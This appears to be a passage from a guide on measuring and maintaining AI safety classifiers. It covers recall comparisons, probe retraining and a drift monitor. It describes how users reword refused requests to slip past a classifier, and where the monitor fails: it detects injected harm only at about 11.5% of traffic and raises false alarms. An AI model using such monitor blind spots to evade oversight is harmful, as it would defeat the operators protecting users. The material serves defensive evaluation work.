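The operator also needs a comparison group when adding context. Tuzhykov told the service where each conversation had taken place, such as a group chat or a helpline, and recall rose from 90.5% to 94.3%. But the vendor had released a new version in the meantime, and recall rose even more on messages without this context, from 90.0% to 97.3%. The added context therefore probably didn't cause the improvement. On helpline conversations, recall fell from 92.9% to 87.6%.

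If reviewers can recognise the harm but the classifier can't, the remaining option is to retrain the classifier on matched harmful and harmless examples. The test items should come from different sources than the training items. A large gain on the test items shows that the earlier scoring function caused the misses. No gain could mean that the examples were poor, that the model was too small, or that its features had lost the information.

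New labels can also help with harms that the original policy left out. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule that a reply violates the policy if it agrees to help with a harmful request, even if the reply itself contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not learned this rule, and on PKU-SafeRLHF their recall for it was about 12 percentage points lower than for the rules they had learned. Probes trained on labels for the new policy raised recall for the new rule to within 1.8 points of the guards' original recall for the learned rules. On WildGuardMix, the probes also raised recall, but a gap remained.

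### When users adapt to the classifier

Users who reword refused requests can make all of these results out of date. Suppose a lower threshold would recover 200 of the 495 misses in the earlier example, or about 40%. If users then reword their requests and get half of those 200 past the classifier, the lower threshold recovers only about 20%. Rescoring a stored set of harmful outputs would still show 40%.

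Checks on harmless traffic can't reveal this either, because harmless users haven't changed their behaviour. If the number of flagged harmful replies falls from 500 to 300 a month, users may be making fewer attempts, or more attempts may be getting past the classifier. If recall is unchanged, a new sample of 10,000 unflagged replies should contain about 3 misses. If there are as many harmful replies as before and more get through, it should contain about 7. Those counts are too close to tell the two explanations apart, but a sample of 100,000 would make it easier, with about 30 misses in the first case and 70 in the second.

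Automatic monitoring can supplement these samples. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor uses the probe's estimates to look for a rise in errors, without new labels. It detected all ten types of harm that they gradually added to a guard's traffic, but typically only when the added material made up 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with no added harm. In a service where one reply in 1,000 is harmful, harmful replies would stay far below that 11.5% even if users adapted completely. An operator therefore has to keep drawing random samples from current traffic and repeat the threshold sweep on the misses they contain.
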